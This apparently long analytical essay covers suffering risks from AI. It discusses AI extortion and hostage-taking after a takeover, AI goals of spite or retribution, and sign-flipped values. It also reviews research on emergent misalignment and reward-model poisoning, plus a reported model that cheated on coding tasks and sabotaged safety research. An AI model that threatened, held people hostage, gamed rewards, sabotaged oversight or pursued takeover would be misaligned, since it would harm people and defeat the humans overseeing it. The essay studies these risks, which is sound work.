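Superintelligent agents might not use such threats against each other. Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off, and two sufficiently capable agents should foresee this and find a deal they both prefer. They would also have better ways to make deals than humans do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that AIs could let others inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. An agent that doesn't know whether it will be the threatener or the target in future conflicts also has a reason to oppose threats in general, because they destroy more value than they transfer.

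The other answer is that rationality doesn't determine which side gives way. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The target might commit to never giving in, and the threatener would see this and give up. But it is just as plausible that the threatener would commit first, and the target would see this and give in. Neither agent has made a mistake in either case. If both commit, the threatener carries out the threat, even though each had a good reason to commit at the time.

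The first answer seems more plausible for agents that have had time to study each other and set up ways to make binding agreements. The second is a greater worry for AIs that are still competing for power, because taking time to build those safeguards could let a rival get ahead. It is also a worry when a rational AI meets a less rational one, because a foolish commitment can still be binding.

Goldstein notes that models of strategic conflict stop applying when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills. An AI that had defeated every rival could take what it wanted without threatening anyone, and would have no need to punish people who couldn't resist. So threats are most likely while several agents still hold power, though they could return if the AI later met another civilization in space.

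## Humans as hostages between powerful agents

An AI that wanted to threaten someone with suffering could create new minds to hurt or use people who are already alive. Even if it had no interest in those people itself, it might keep them because another powerful agent wanted them safe. Whether this could happen depends on who would still care about humans after a takeover and what they could offer the AI.

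### Who might bargain over people

| Who might care about people | What it could offer the AI | Whether the AI could expect to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI aligned with humans | Energy, computing power, territory, an end to fighting | Yes, as long as neither AI has won |
| A human group with weapons or computers | Surrender or cooperation | Yes, but perhaps only for a short time |
| An alien civilization | Peace, trade, territory | Possibly, after millions of years |
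| Agents it will never meet | Help for its goals somewhere out of its reach | Only if it accepts an unusual kind of reasoning |

An aligned AI, meaning one that wants what humans want, would have the most to offer. But a misaligned AI that had seized effectively all power would have no such rival, so the two could bargain only if power were divided, for example if one controlled the Earth and the other controlled most of the machinery in space.

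A human group might still control some nuclear weapons or a large data centre. The AI would give the group resources in exchange for its surrender, but never more than the AI would lose by fighting. If a war would destroy 3 per cent of the AI's resources, the group can get at most 3 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to reduce what it would lose in a war before it bargains, perhaps by building missile defences or bribing a technician to disable the warheads.

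Hostages would weaken the group further. If its only alternative to a deal is death, it should accept any deal even slightly better than death. But if the AI can credibly threaten to torture the group's families, the group might accept a deal it considers worse than death.

Aliens would probably arrive much later. Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model assumes that some civilizations expand rapidly through space, and that we don't see them because they are rare and so recent that their light hasn't reached us yet. If the model is right, an AI from Earth might meet one within hundreds of millions of years. It is less clear that aliens would give anything in exchange for humans. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about deaths from AI takeover argued that even kind aliens would do so only if they minded our absence in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The commenter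 gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that the prospect of dealing with aliens would lead an AI to keep us.

Acausal trade is bargaining between agents that never meet or communicate. For example, an aligned AI in an unreachable part of reality might predict that our AI will spare humans if someone makes paperclips in return. It then makes some paperclips, and our AI, predicting this, spares the humans. Rolf Nelson proposed a related scheme in 2007. He promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate AIs that had turned against their makers and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real AI that had turned against its makers couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare humanity to avoid being switched off.

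Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, thinks nearly all such distant agents might have better uses for their resources, but that a few generous ones could be enough. The commenter put the chance of rescue by humans in other branches of reality at about 1 per cent, because they expected the surviving branches to be too few to have much to bargain with.

### Keeping people to sell them

An AI that keeps people alive can still kill them later, but it can't bring them back if it kills them now. Even an AI indifferent to humans might therefore preserve them in case someone else turns out to value them. A civilization it met in the distant future might want to buy people. That civilization might also refuse to trade with an AI that had destroyed its makers, since this suggests the AI would betray weaker partners.

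Keeping people alive could be worthwhile for the AI even if the chance of finding a buyer were low. By the earlier estimate, the AI would give up about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could have to keep them alive. If a buyer would give the AI a billionth of that total for them, keeping them is worthwhile when the chance of finding such a buyer is above 1.7 per cent.

This reasoning also depends on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that considers only what its actions cause will spare people only if it expects someone to find out and respond. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence about the world might spare people, because that could suggest that AIs like it get along with others, or kill them, because that could suggest that it is the ruthless kind that survives. The case for sparing people is strongest for an AI that sees itself as choosing for every AI that reasons as it does, because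 it would benefit if the others also showed restraint.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses about 40 arguments of this type to a future AI, hoping it will read them early in its development. He proposes a "great universal deal" in which humans, aliens, the owners of any simulation we live in and later AIs all respect the lives and values of their creators. He also argues that people's atoms are worth less to an AI than even a small chance that people will be useful. An AI that controlled a galaxy could give humanity the energy of 100,000 stars by giving up a millionth of its resources. Turchin estimates that publishing the message improves our chances of survival by roughly 1 per cent. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes also sending a message into space, asking aliens to favour AIs that have treated their creators well.

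One problem with this argument is that aliens might want almost anything, including beetles and oil paintings, so it would also be a reason for the AI to preserve everything else. The AI would presumably keep samples instead. If 10,000 people were enough to satisfy any likely buyer, it would need to keep only one person in 800,000.

The people the AI did keep might live fairly well. Suppose a buyer would give 10 units of resources for people who are flourishing, 4 for people who are barely alive and nothing for corpses. If good treatment uses half a unit more than bare survival, the AI ends up with 5.5 units more by treating its captives well than by barely keeping them alive. Any suffering would be a by-product that reduced what the buyer would give.

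But this assumes that the buyer can tell how people are doing. If the buyer can check only that they are alive, the AI gains nothing from treating them well. The AI might even alter their brains so that they smile at every inspection. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worried that urging an AI to preserve humanity trades a risk of extinction for a risk of suffering, because none of the arguments clearly gives the AI a reason to give people lives worth living.

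### When a seller starts to hurt people

Let R be the ransom, p the chance that the buyer pays if the captives are unharmed, and q the chance that it pays if the seller hurts them. Let d be what the seller loses by hurting them, for example because some die or because other customers stop dealing with it. Hurting them then pays when

(q − p)R > d.

If the buyer is already willing to pay, the probability of payment, p, is close to 1 and pain can raise it only slightly. The danger is greatest when the buyer hesitates and the seller has no other customers to lose.

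Until 2010, Eritrean refugees generally crossed Egypt's Sinai desert to Israel without trouble, according to Human Rights Watch's *I Wanted to Lie Down and Die* (2014). Then smugglers began holding their own customers for ransom. Traffickers commonly tortured captives while their relatives listened on the phone. openDemocracy's *Tortured for ransom* puts the number of people involved between 2009 and 2014 at roughly 25,000 to 30,000.

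A 17-year-old trafficker told Human Rights Watch that he bought Eritreans for about $10,000 each and demanded $33,000 from their families. About two in ten paid in full. If those families paid only because of the torture, it brought in an average of $6,600 per captive, not counting partial payments from other families. Three people in his most recent group of four died because he beat them too hard. He sometimes bandaged captives' wounds so he could keep torturing them. His figures are one criminal's recollections, but the method was widespread. Scoop's *Egypt/Sudan* describes the evidence as 37 interviews with Eritreans by Human Rights Watch, 22 more by an Egyptian organization, and the accounts of two traffickers.

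This suffering was a means by the removal test, because hearing the screams persuaded relatives to pay. Greenblatt mentions threats as one unlikely reason for an AI to harm surviving humans. An AI might issue the threat itself or accept payment from another system to carry it out, and he expects this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, so even a small chance of it matters. Preserving people for sale, by contrast, would often be better for them than the alternative.

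Paying a captor might not end the danger to hostages. One survivor's family paid $3,500 to his first kidnappers, who then sold him to a second group that demanded $33,000. An aligned AI that pays a captor to treat people well could also face new demands for as long as the captor holds them. The AI would do better to pay for their release into its own territory.

### How caring about people creates hostages

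Threats work only on agents that care about the threatened harm. An aligned AI's concern for people would therefore give its rivals a reason to capture them, and the more the AI was willing to give up for their safety, the more a rival could demand. If alignment succeeded only partly, so that some powerful AIs cared about people and others didn't, people might face a danger they wouldn't face if every AI were indifferent to them.

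Some people who worry about s-risks think hostage-taking would become likely in a world with ten to a hundred powerful AIs. If, for example, each AI independently had a 5 per cent chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one did would be 40 per cent with ten AIs and over 99 per cent with a hundred. Most of the others would be indifferent to humans and could gain by threatening them.

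But the AIs' values might not be independent. If developers build them by similar methods, they may nearly all care about people or nearly all be indifferent. Either way, there would be fewer pairs in which one AI would hold humans hostage and the other would make concessions to free them. AIs that care about humans would also have a reason to hide it, because a rival that can't tell which AIs care doesn't know whom to threaten. However, an AI that hides its concern can't openly negotiate for people's release.

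An aligned AI would also be the agent most likely to rescue people or negotiate a share of the future for them. Without one, the default after a takeover is death or neglect. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should therefore still hope for at least one aligned AI, even if others are hostile, though those who give much more weight to extreme suffering might be less sure.

### Reasons it might not happen

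The most important objection is that a single dominant AI would have nobody to bargain with. One AI could hold people hostage against another only if someone had solved alignment, neither AI had defeated the other, and the hostile AI preferred blackmail to its other options. If these conditions had chances of 30, 30 and 10 per cent, each given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.9 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the probability falls. Complete victory would also remove the human group, leaving only aliens and agents the AI will never meet. The AI might have to explore for billions of years to be sure it was alone.

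Another objection to using copies of people as hostages is that an aligned AI might refuse to make concessions to protect them unless the captor could prove that they were conscious, which nobody knows how to do. Living people would be better hostages because they don't raise this difficulty. Doubt might not protect the copies for long, however. If the aligned AI thought there was a 10 per cent chance that copies could feel, and so counted ten of them as one person, the captor could threaten ten times as many. Copies would be useless as hostages only if the aligned AI firmly refused to consider them at all.

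A captor might also do without real hostages. It could kill everyone and send a distant buyer fake evidence that they were well, or fake screams. In a similar fraud during the Lebanese hostage crisis of the 1980s, con men who claimed to be in contact with the kidnappers got a down payment from the Church of England, according to Jenkins's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), published by the research organization RAND. If buyers expect fakes, they will give a ransom only in return for proof that is hard to forge. When such proof takes more resources than the ransom is worth, the captor has no reason to keep anyone alive. The captor could also destroy people's bodies, keep scans of their brains, and threaten to run the scans if the buyer refused. The people in storage would feel nothing unless the captor carried out the threat.

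### Evidence from human kidnapping

Researchers disagree about whether paying ransoms leads to more kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used a statistical model to compare changes in the rate of kidnapping across three groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in to kidnappers. They found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013.

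By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It used a database of 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. Captors took 225 Americans and 137 Britons, whose governments say they don't pay, compared with 148 Italians and 143 French people, whose governments reportedly do. But these totals aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were within kidnappers' reach.

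The policies also differ less in practice than they seem to. Jenkins reports that kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7 per cent of American cases from 2001 to 2013, and in 23.8 per cent of cases involving the countries thought to pay most readily. Some of the American concessions may have come from other governments or private parties. The studies therefore compare one rate of concessions with another about twice as high, so they can't show what would happen if kidnappers never got anything.

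Jenkins adds that kidnappers often seize whoever is available and may not know a victim's nationality. He thinks the likelihood of arrest and punishment matters more than ransom policy. Refusing to make concessions can also shift the threat to someone else. When Argentina's government refused in the 1970s, guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

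Ransoms can strengthen kidnappers, whether or not they lead to more kidnappings. Lewis (2026) reports in *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* that a payment for one hostage seized in late 2025 helped pay for militant advances across West Africa. In Nigeria, ransom payments more than tripled in the year to June 2026, to about $5.8 million, while abductions rose by 66 per cent (Africanews, 2026). This doesn't show that the payments caused the abductions, particularly since two mass kidnappings made up almost 90 per cent of the total paid.

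#### How captors treat people they expect to sell

The evidence on what happens after capture is more consistent. In New America's data, jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. Jenkins describes another study, by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, in which jihadist captors executed 47 per cent of American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners. Ransom policy probably does not fully explain these differences, because the groups were also at war with the United States and wanted revenge.

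About 98 per cent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely, according to political economist Anja Shortland's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016), although the article cites no data for the figure. The insurers work through Lloyd's of London and use experienced negotiators, who bargain slowly to keep ransoms low. Nobody will negotiate with kidnappers known for killing their victims. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* likewise finds that the insurance industry gives kidnappers a reason to limit violence.

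The Sinai traffickers also expected payment, but they tortured their captives to get it. The captives' relatives had little money and no professional negotiators, and the police did little to interfere. *Human Trafficking in the Sinai* (van Reisen, Estefanos and Rijken) reports that many captives died in captivity or after release, often even after someone had paid. The prospect of a ransom gives a captor a reason to keep captives alive until someone pays, but it protects them from pain only if hurting them would lose the captor future business.

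#### How far this applies to AIs

Deterring hostage-taking would matter less after an AI takeover than it does for governments, because the AI would already hold the people. Their fate would depend more on how hostages are treated after capture, and refusal to pay has been associated with worse outcomes at that stage. However, AIs that could read each other's programs might make a refusal far more believable than any government can, which would discourage captors from taking hostages in the first place. The United States, for example, secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to help free hostages in Lebanon, despite its official policy against such deals.

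No police force could arrest a powerful AI, although several AIs might join together to punish one that took hostages. Shortland notes that terrorists often torture or kill citizens of countries that refuse to negotiate, to pressure others that might pay. An AI holding all of humanity hostage could do this to one person in a million, or 8,000 people, and still have almost all of its hostages. A human kidnapper who receives a ransom has to find another victim, but an AI that could scan brains might keep a copy of each person it released and demand a second ransom for the copy.

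## Goals that are themselves about minds

If an AI's final goal is to have minds in a condition that involves suffering, the resources it uses on those minds directly serve its goal. A captor who hurts hostages to get something else could stop if given a better offer or an easier method, but neither would stop this AI. The amount of suffering would depend on the specific goal.

### A distorted idea of welfare

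In a Reducing Suffering essay on near misses, Tomasik imagines that people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds are prone to depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik calls this scenario MisconfiguredMinds. He expects this AI to produce much less suffering for a given amount of resources than one whose goal was to make its creatures suffer.

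But this AI would make an enormous number of minds. In the earlier example, an indifferent AI used a trillionth of a galaxy's output to run minds that suffered. An AI whose goal is to create minds would use nearly all of the output, so it could run almost a trillion times as many. Even if only one in a billion of them suffered, about a thousand times as many minds would suffer as in the earlier example.

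The total would also depend on whose happiness people had asked for. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the resources it needs for one human. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human should then consider a universe of miserable cows worse than one of miserable people.

A goal that people meant to be about happiness might also not involve minds at all. If an AI learned to value smiles, it could fill space with tiny models of smiling faces, and nobody would suffer.

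### Humans in a fixed state

An AI might instead want existing people to stay in a particular state, such as alive or unchanged. If its only goal is to keep hearts beating, it will keep a person's heart beating for as long as it can, even when that person is in agony and wants to die. It gains nothing by relieving the pain.

This could be dreadful for the people alive now, but the goal might require only those eight billion. By the earlier estimate, they would have to live in misery for a trillion years to match all the suffering in Earth's history. The outcome would reach the scale of an s-risk only if the AI's goal also involved creating more people.

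### Retribution

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions, such as when they have wronged it. A vengeful AI has a reason to keep punishing people even when there is nobody left to deter, unlike an AI that punishes only as a deterrent.

Human revenge often goes beyond deterrence. According to a review that Macé and colleagues quote, people choosing a punishment focus more on whether it matches the offence than on whether it will prevent future harm. In economic games, people take revenge even on players they know they will never meet again. Some religions have taught that sinners deserve eternal torment.

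The amount of suffering depends on whom the AI blames and whether it limits the punishment. Suppose it blames everyone alive for a year it spent locked in a laboratory. If it locks each person up for a year in return, the total is eight billion years of confinement. If it thinks no punishment is long enough, the total is limited only by the AI's energy supply.

### Spite

An AI could also want to frustrate the preferences of everyone, or of a particular group, without any grievance. Macé and colleagues think a general, unconditional wish to seriously harm others is rare in humans. Hostility towards other groups is more common, and seems to have played a large part in genocides.

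A spiteful AI could frustrate people's preferences without making them suffer. Most people want to live, so it might kill them. But if it wanted as much frustration as possible, it would have a reason to keep people alive, and to create new minds with strong desires that it could frustrate.

Spite also makes wars harder to avoid. In the earlier example of an evenly matched war, each side expected to end up with 0.4 of the resources, so both preferred any split that gave each of them more than that. Suppose that each side now values its own share minus s times the other's share. It prefers a share x to war only if

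x − s(1 − x) > 0.4 − 0.4s,

which means that x must be greater than (0.4 + 0.6s)/(1 + s). If s is 0.5, each side needs about 0.47, so they can agree only on a nearly equal split. If s is 1, each needs more than half, and no peaceful split can satisfy both.

### The exact reverse of human values

Tomasik's other scenario, SignFlip, begins with an AI that contains a perfect description of human values, V. People tell it to maximize V, but a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory and it maximizes −V instead, which by definition means seeking the worst possible outcome according to V. It then spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment.

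Tomasik offers this as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would protect against cosmic rays. People also make sign errors, but several teams could write out the AI's goal independently and compare the results.

People have made similar mistakes. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked whether a suspicious email to its chairman was real. A colleague meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the chairman's account. Even a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

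#### When caring about suffering makes things worse

The more completely people describe what they care about, the more things a sign-flipped AI would work against. For example, if they included the welfare of insects, the AI would torment insects too.

Tomasik uses a calculation to show why this could matter to people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. If people give an AI a concern for suffering, the AI might remove all of that millionth, but with probability p the concern's sign flips and the AI creates as much suffering as possible. Expected suffering is then p of the maximum, so the concern does more harm than good if p is greater than one in a million. Daniel Kokotajlo's informal guess for the probability of a sign flip, about one in 30,000, is well above that.

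The result depends on the invented default of one millionth, and Tomasik doesn't treat the result as his overall view. He thinks concern for suffering is valuable at least among people who might research these problems, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write that concern into an AI.

### Tomasik's curve

Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss, in which an AI gets human values slightly wrong, to be close to zero with no alignment research, zero with perfect research, and highest somewhere in between. Without the research, an AI might care only about paperclips and not be aimed at human values at all, while perfect research would produce an AI that had learned them exactly. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of either 0 or 100 per cent.

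In a simple, made-up version, let x be the quality of alignment research, from 0 to 1. Suppose an AI's goals concern human values with probability x, and if they do, it gets those values right with probability x. The chance of a near miss is then x(1 − x). The last two columns of the table show expected suffering if an indifferent AI causes 1 unit, an aligned AI causes none, and a near miss causes either 10 units or half a unit.

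| Quality of research (x) | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Aligned AI | Expected suffering, near miss = 10 | Expected suffering, near miss = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 64% | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The chance of a near miss rises and then falls whatever numbers are in the last two columns, but total suffering rises at first only if a near miss is worse than an indifferent AI. Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture. An indifferent AI would not avoid them if it found a use for simulating people in pain. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and so create far fewer sentient minds than an aligned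 AI would.

However, outcomes like SignFlip could be bad enough to outweigh everything else even if they are very unlikely. If one near miss in a thousand caused 10,000 units of suffering and the rest caused half a unit each, the average would be about 10.5 units, and the first of the two suffering columns would be roughly right. Tomasik says he has no firm opinion, but he suggests that people worried about near misses should work on preventing them specifically, because this is likely to achieve more than speeding up or slowing down alignment research in general.

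### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky proposed one way to do this in 2017. He thought early AIs should not contain any description of V, because flipping a single sign could make an AI that contains V pursue −V.

Yudkowsky first considered adding a decoy to the AI's goals. The AI would treat a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it as the worst thing that could exist. If the sign of its goals flipped, it would fill the universe with harmless pieces of paper, and anyone who wanted to threaten it would threaten to make the paper. He rejected this version of surrogate goals because it was unstable. The AI would realize that the only reason anyone might make the paper was that its own goals named it, and would leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

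The decoy might last longer if it were something that would occasionally happen anyway, because deleting it from the AI's goals wouldn't stop it from happening. The AI would then have to dislike the decoy enough to make a small effort to prevent it, but not so much that the AI neglected everything else.

Yudkowsky preferred to give an early AI limited tasks and have it avoid every side effect that its operators had not approved. People labelling examples for it would give the same "bad" label to death and to anything worse than death. The AI would lack the information to tell torture from extinction, so reversing its goals wouldn't make it aim for torture in particular. Early AIs should therefore not try to learn human values in full.

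One reader objected that such an AI would have no preference if it had to choose between extinction and something worse, and that it would refuse to let a severely ill person die even if they were begging for death. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. To learn that people value being free of pain, for example, it would have to compare that with being in pain.

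The proposal is particularly hard to apply to language models, because they learn from descriptions of torture and hell before anyone labels an example for them. Using a single label later might stop them from aiming at such outcomes, but it wouldn't remove the concepts.

### Evidence about the goals that training produces

The waste argument is more reassuring if an AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. Several experiments suggest that training is much more likely than a random draw to produce behaviour aimed at, or against, what people want.

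#### The reward-sign bug

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model stayed fluent while it learned to write what people disliked. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

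Nobody suffered, and the mistake was obvious from the output. But the bug shows that a sign error can make a system pursue the worst outcome people have described to it, instead of just breaking the system. The low ratings gave the model a bad outcome to aim for, which Yudkowsky wanted designers to avoid.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that reversed labels are still common in data on human preferences. If they are scattered at random among a majority of correct labels, they should weaken the training signal without reversing it. A consistent set of reversed labels can do much more damage. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes an experiment on a reward model, a program that scores answers while another AI is being trained. The model had learned from 26 million comparisons and was then retrained on 1,000 more, all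 medical or all financial, with the harmful answer marked as better. Before the retraining, it never preferred harmful advice in the paper's test. Afterwards it did so 86 to 97 per cent of the time, on average, in the seven fields it had not been retrained on.

The retrained model lost only about 5 points on a standard test of reward models, so a general quality check might have missed the reversal. When Puri and Prakash instead trained it to prefer politer medical answers, it still preferred sound advice about 90 per cent of the time. The reversal was incomplete. On open-ended questions, such as what an AI would do as ruler of the world, the model preferred the harmful answer only 17 per cent of the time after medical training and 37 per cent after financial training.

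#### Emergent misalignment

Language models can change in a similar way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers also got the effect by rewarding o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers.

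The table's rates for OpenAI's models come from *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), which summarizes the work by Wang and colleagues. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), and the last row comes from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026).

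| Model | Narrow training | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wrong advice or insecure code | 60–70% |
| o3-mini | Rewards for wrong answers | 20–60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 41% |
| Four smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families | Subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice | 17–35% |

The researchers used different questions and grading methods, so these rates are only roughly comparable. Models trained on good advice instead gave almost no misaligned answers. All of these models are now old or small, but Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, sees no sign that larger models are immune (80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, 2026).

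The usual explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from human writing, and that training on bad behavior in one narrow area makes the malicious characters more active. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns in other models, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did.

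These results weaken the argument that simple goals are more likely than goals about suffering. That argument assumed that describing a mind and its suffering takes many extra bits. But o3-mini received only a score for each answer, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it became broadly malicious because it already had some idea of malice. A trained model may therefore need very little new information to become hostile to people.

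#### What hostile text shows about goals

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promoted something illegal or unethical. A model could score highly by recommending fraud, so a high rate of misaligned answers doesn't mean that the model has people's suffering as a goal.

The hostility is also inconsistent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions. Evans notes that a model may give a hostile answer to a question and then a helpful one when asked again. Some hostile answers sound like jokes, while others, such as a dinner party guest list of leading Nazis, seem sincere.

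In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad advice or code. They asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Three versions nearly always chose the misaligned AI. The other three always chose the aligned AI, although each gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on between 65 and 97 per cent of test questions. A model's harmful answers and its description of itself can therefore suggest different goals, and neither reliably predicts what it would do with power.

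This kind of hostility is also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it from GPT-4o by training the model on 120 examples of secure code. But GPT-4o had no opportunity to resist this training, so we can't infer from this result whether a more capable AI would try to keep its hostile goals.

A model's actions are better evidence than its answers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic trained a model whose cheating on coding tasks led to broader misalignment, and when the model was asked to help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. This shows that emergent misalignment can affect a model's actions as well as its answers. But the model could have had many reasons to obstruct the researchers, and wanting them to suffer is not the most likely.

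The experiments therefore make goals directed against people more plausible than they would be if goals were drawn at random, but give little evidence that an AI would have a lasting goal of causing suffering. Even a small chance of such a goal matters, though. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that if AIs end up misaligned, it would prefer them to be indifferent to us rather than malicious, because sadistic or spiteful AIs could produce outcomes much worse than the loss of everything valuable.

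### How training could select for spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could make an AI spiteful:

- Spite makes its threats believable. If other agents know that an AI enjoys hurting those who defy it, they are more likely to give in, so it earns more reward.
- Harming others earns reward directly, as it does in a contest where only the best performer survives.
- The AI learns from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
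- The AI carries a useful habit too far. For example, it might learn to punish cheats and then come to want harsh punishment for its own sake.

In a contest, the scoring rule can determine whether an AI learns to harm its rival. Suppose the AI can either work, which raises its score by 3 points, or sabotage the rival, which lowers its own score by 1 and the rival's by 5. If the developers reward the AI's own score, it does better to work. If they reward its lead over the rival, it learns to sabotage, because sabotage adds 4 points to the lead and working adds only 3.

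Spite makes threats more effective only if others can see it. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which preferences about other agents gave no advantage when those agents couldn't observe those preferences. Training can also fail to correct an AI that would retaliate too harshly, because if every AI in a simulation cooperates for fear of endless retaliation, none of them ever retaliates.

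An AI may need very little data to imitate someone. In an experiment that Evans describes, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless facts about Hitler's life and tastes, without naming him or mentioning politics. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views. The researchers set this up deliberately, but the experiment shows that an AI can acquire a murderous character's hatred of particular groups from examples that contain none of it.

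Developers could reduce these pressures by rewarding AIs for their own scores, using fewer zero-sum games, and removing examples of pointless revenge from the training data. Macé and colleagues worry that rivals might offer worse deals to an aligned AI that seemed less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how an AI was trained.

It is less clear whether spite learned in training would become part of an AI's final goal. If early habits become final goals, removing spiteful habits early could help, provided developers can predict which habits will last. If early habits don't matter, developers would have to change what is rewarded throughout training. Macé and colleagues are not confident that they could reduce spite in a misaligned AI by either method.

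### Whether a reflective agent would drop its spite

One reply is that a superintelligence would examine its own motives and drop a concern as specific as hurting people, perhaps because it recognized its spite as an accident of training. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the related possibility that a perfectly rational AI's behaviour would depend entirely on its goals, beliefs and way of making decisions. A hostile character picked up from human writing would then affect its behaviour only if it had become part of those goals.

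This is a good reply if the spite is only a habit or a tactic. An AI that learned to retaliate because retaliation deterred its rivals would have no reason to continue once it had no rivals. An AI whose hostility came from imitating a villain might stop when the imitation got in the way of something it wanted more.

The reply is much weaker if hurting people is a final goal. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has. Macé and colleagues focus on spiteful preferences because agents generally try to preserve what they want. Yudkowsky's AI would delete its decoy because deleting it prevents the outcome the decoy makes it want to avoid. But a vengeful AI that deleted its desire for revenge would get less revenge, so the change would be a mistake by its own standards.

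Reflection hasn't reliably removed the desire for revenge in humans either, as centuries of theological arguments for eternal punishment show. An AI with several conflicting goals might still give up its spite in a compromise among them. But an AI that wanted only −V would have no other goal to compromise with, and thinking more clearly would just make it better at achieving −V.

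## Published estimates of suffering outcomes and extinction

Very few people have published a probability for any of the suffering outcomes described so far. Estimates of extinction and takeover are much more common, but most of them either count some fates worse than death as deaths or group them with extinction, so subtracting these estimates from 100% does not give the chance of something worse.

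### Deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research contains the most detailed estimate. If a misaligned AI takes over, he thinks human extinction is about 25 per cent likely, and he expects about half of the people then alive to die. He considers three causes: the AI's industry might make the Earth uninhabitable, the AI might actively want people dead, or killing them might help it take and keep power.

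| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Motives to kill | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself | Not given | 5% | 25% |

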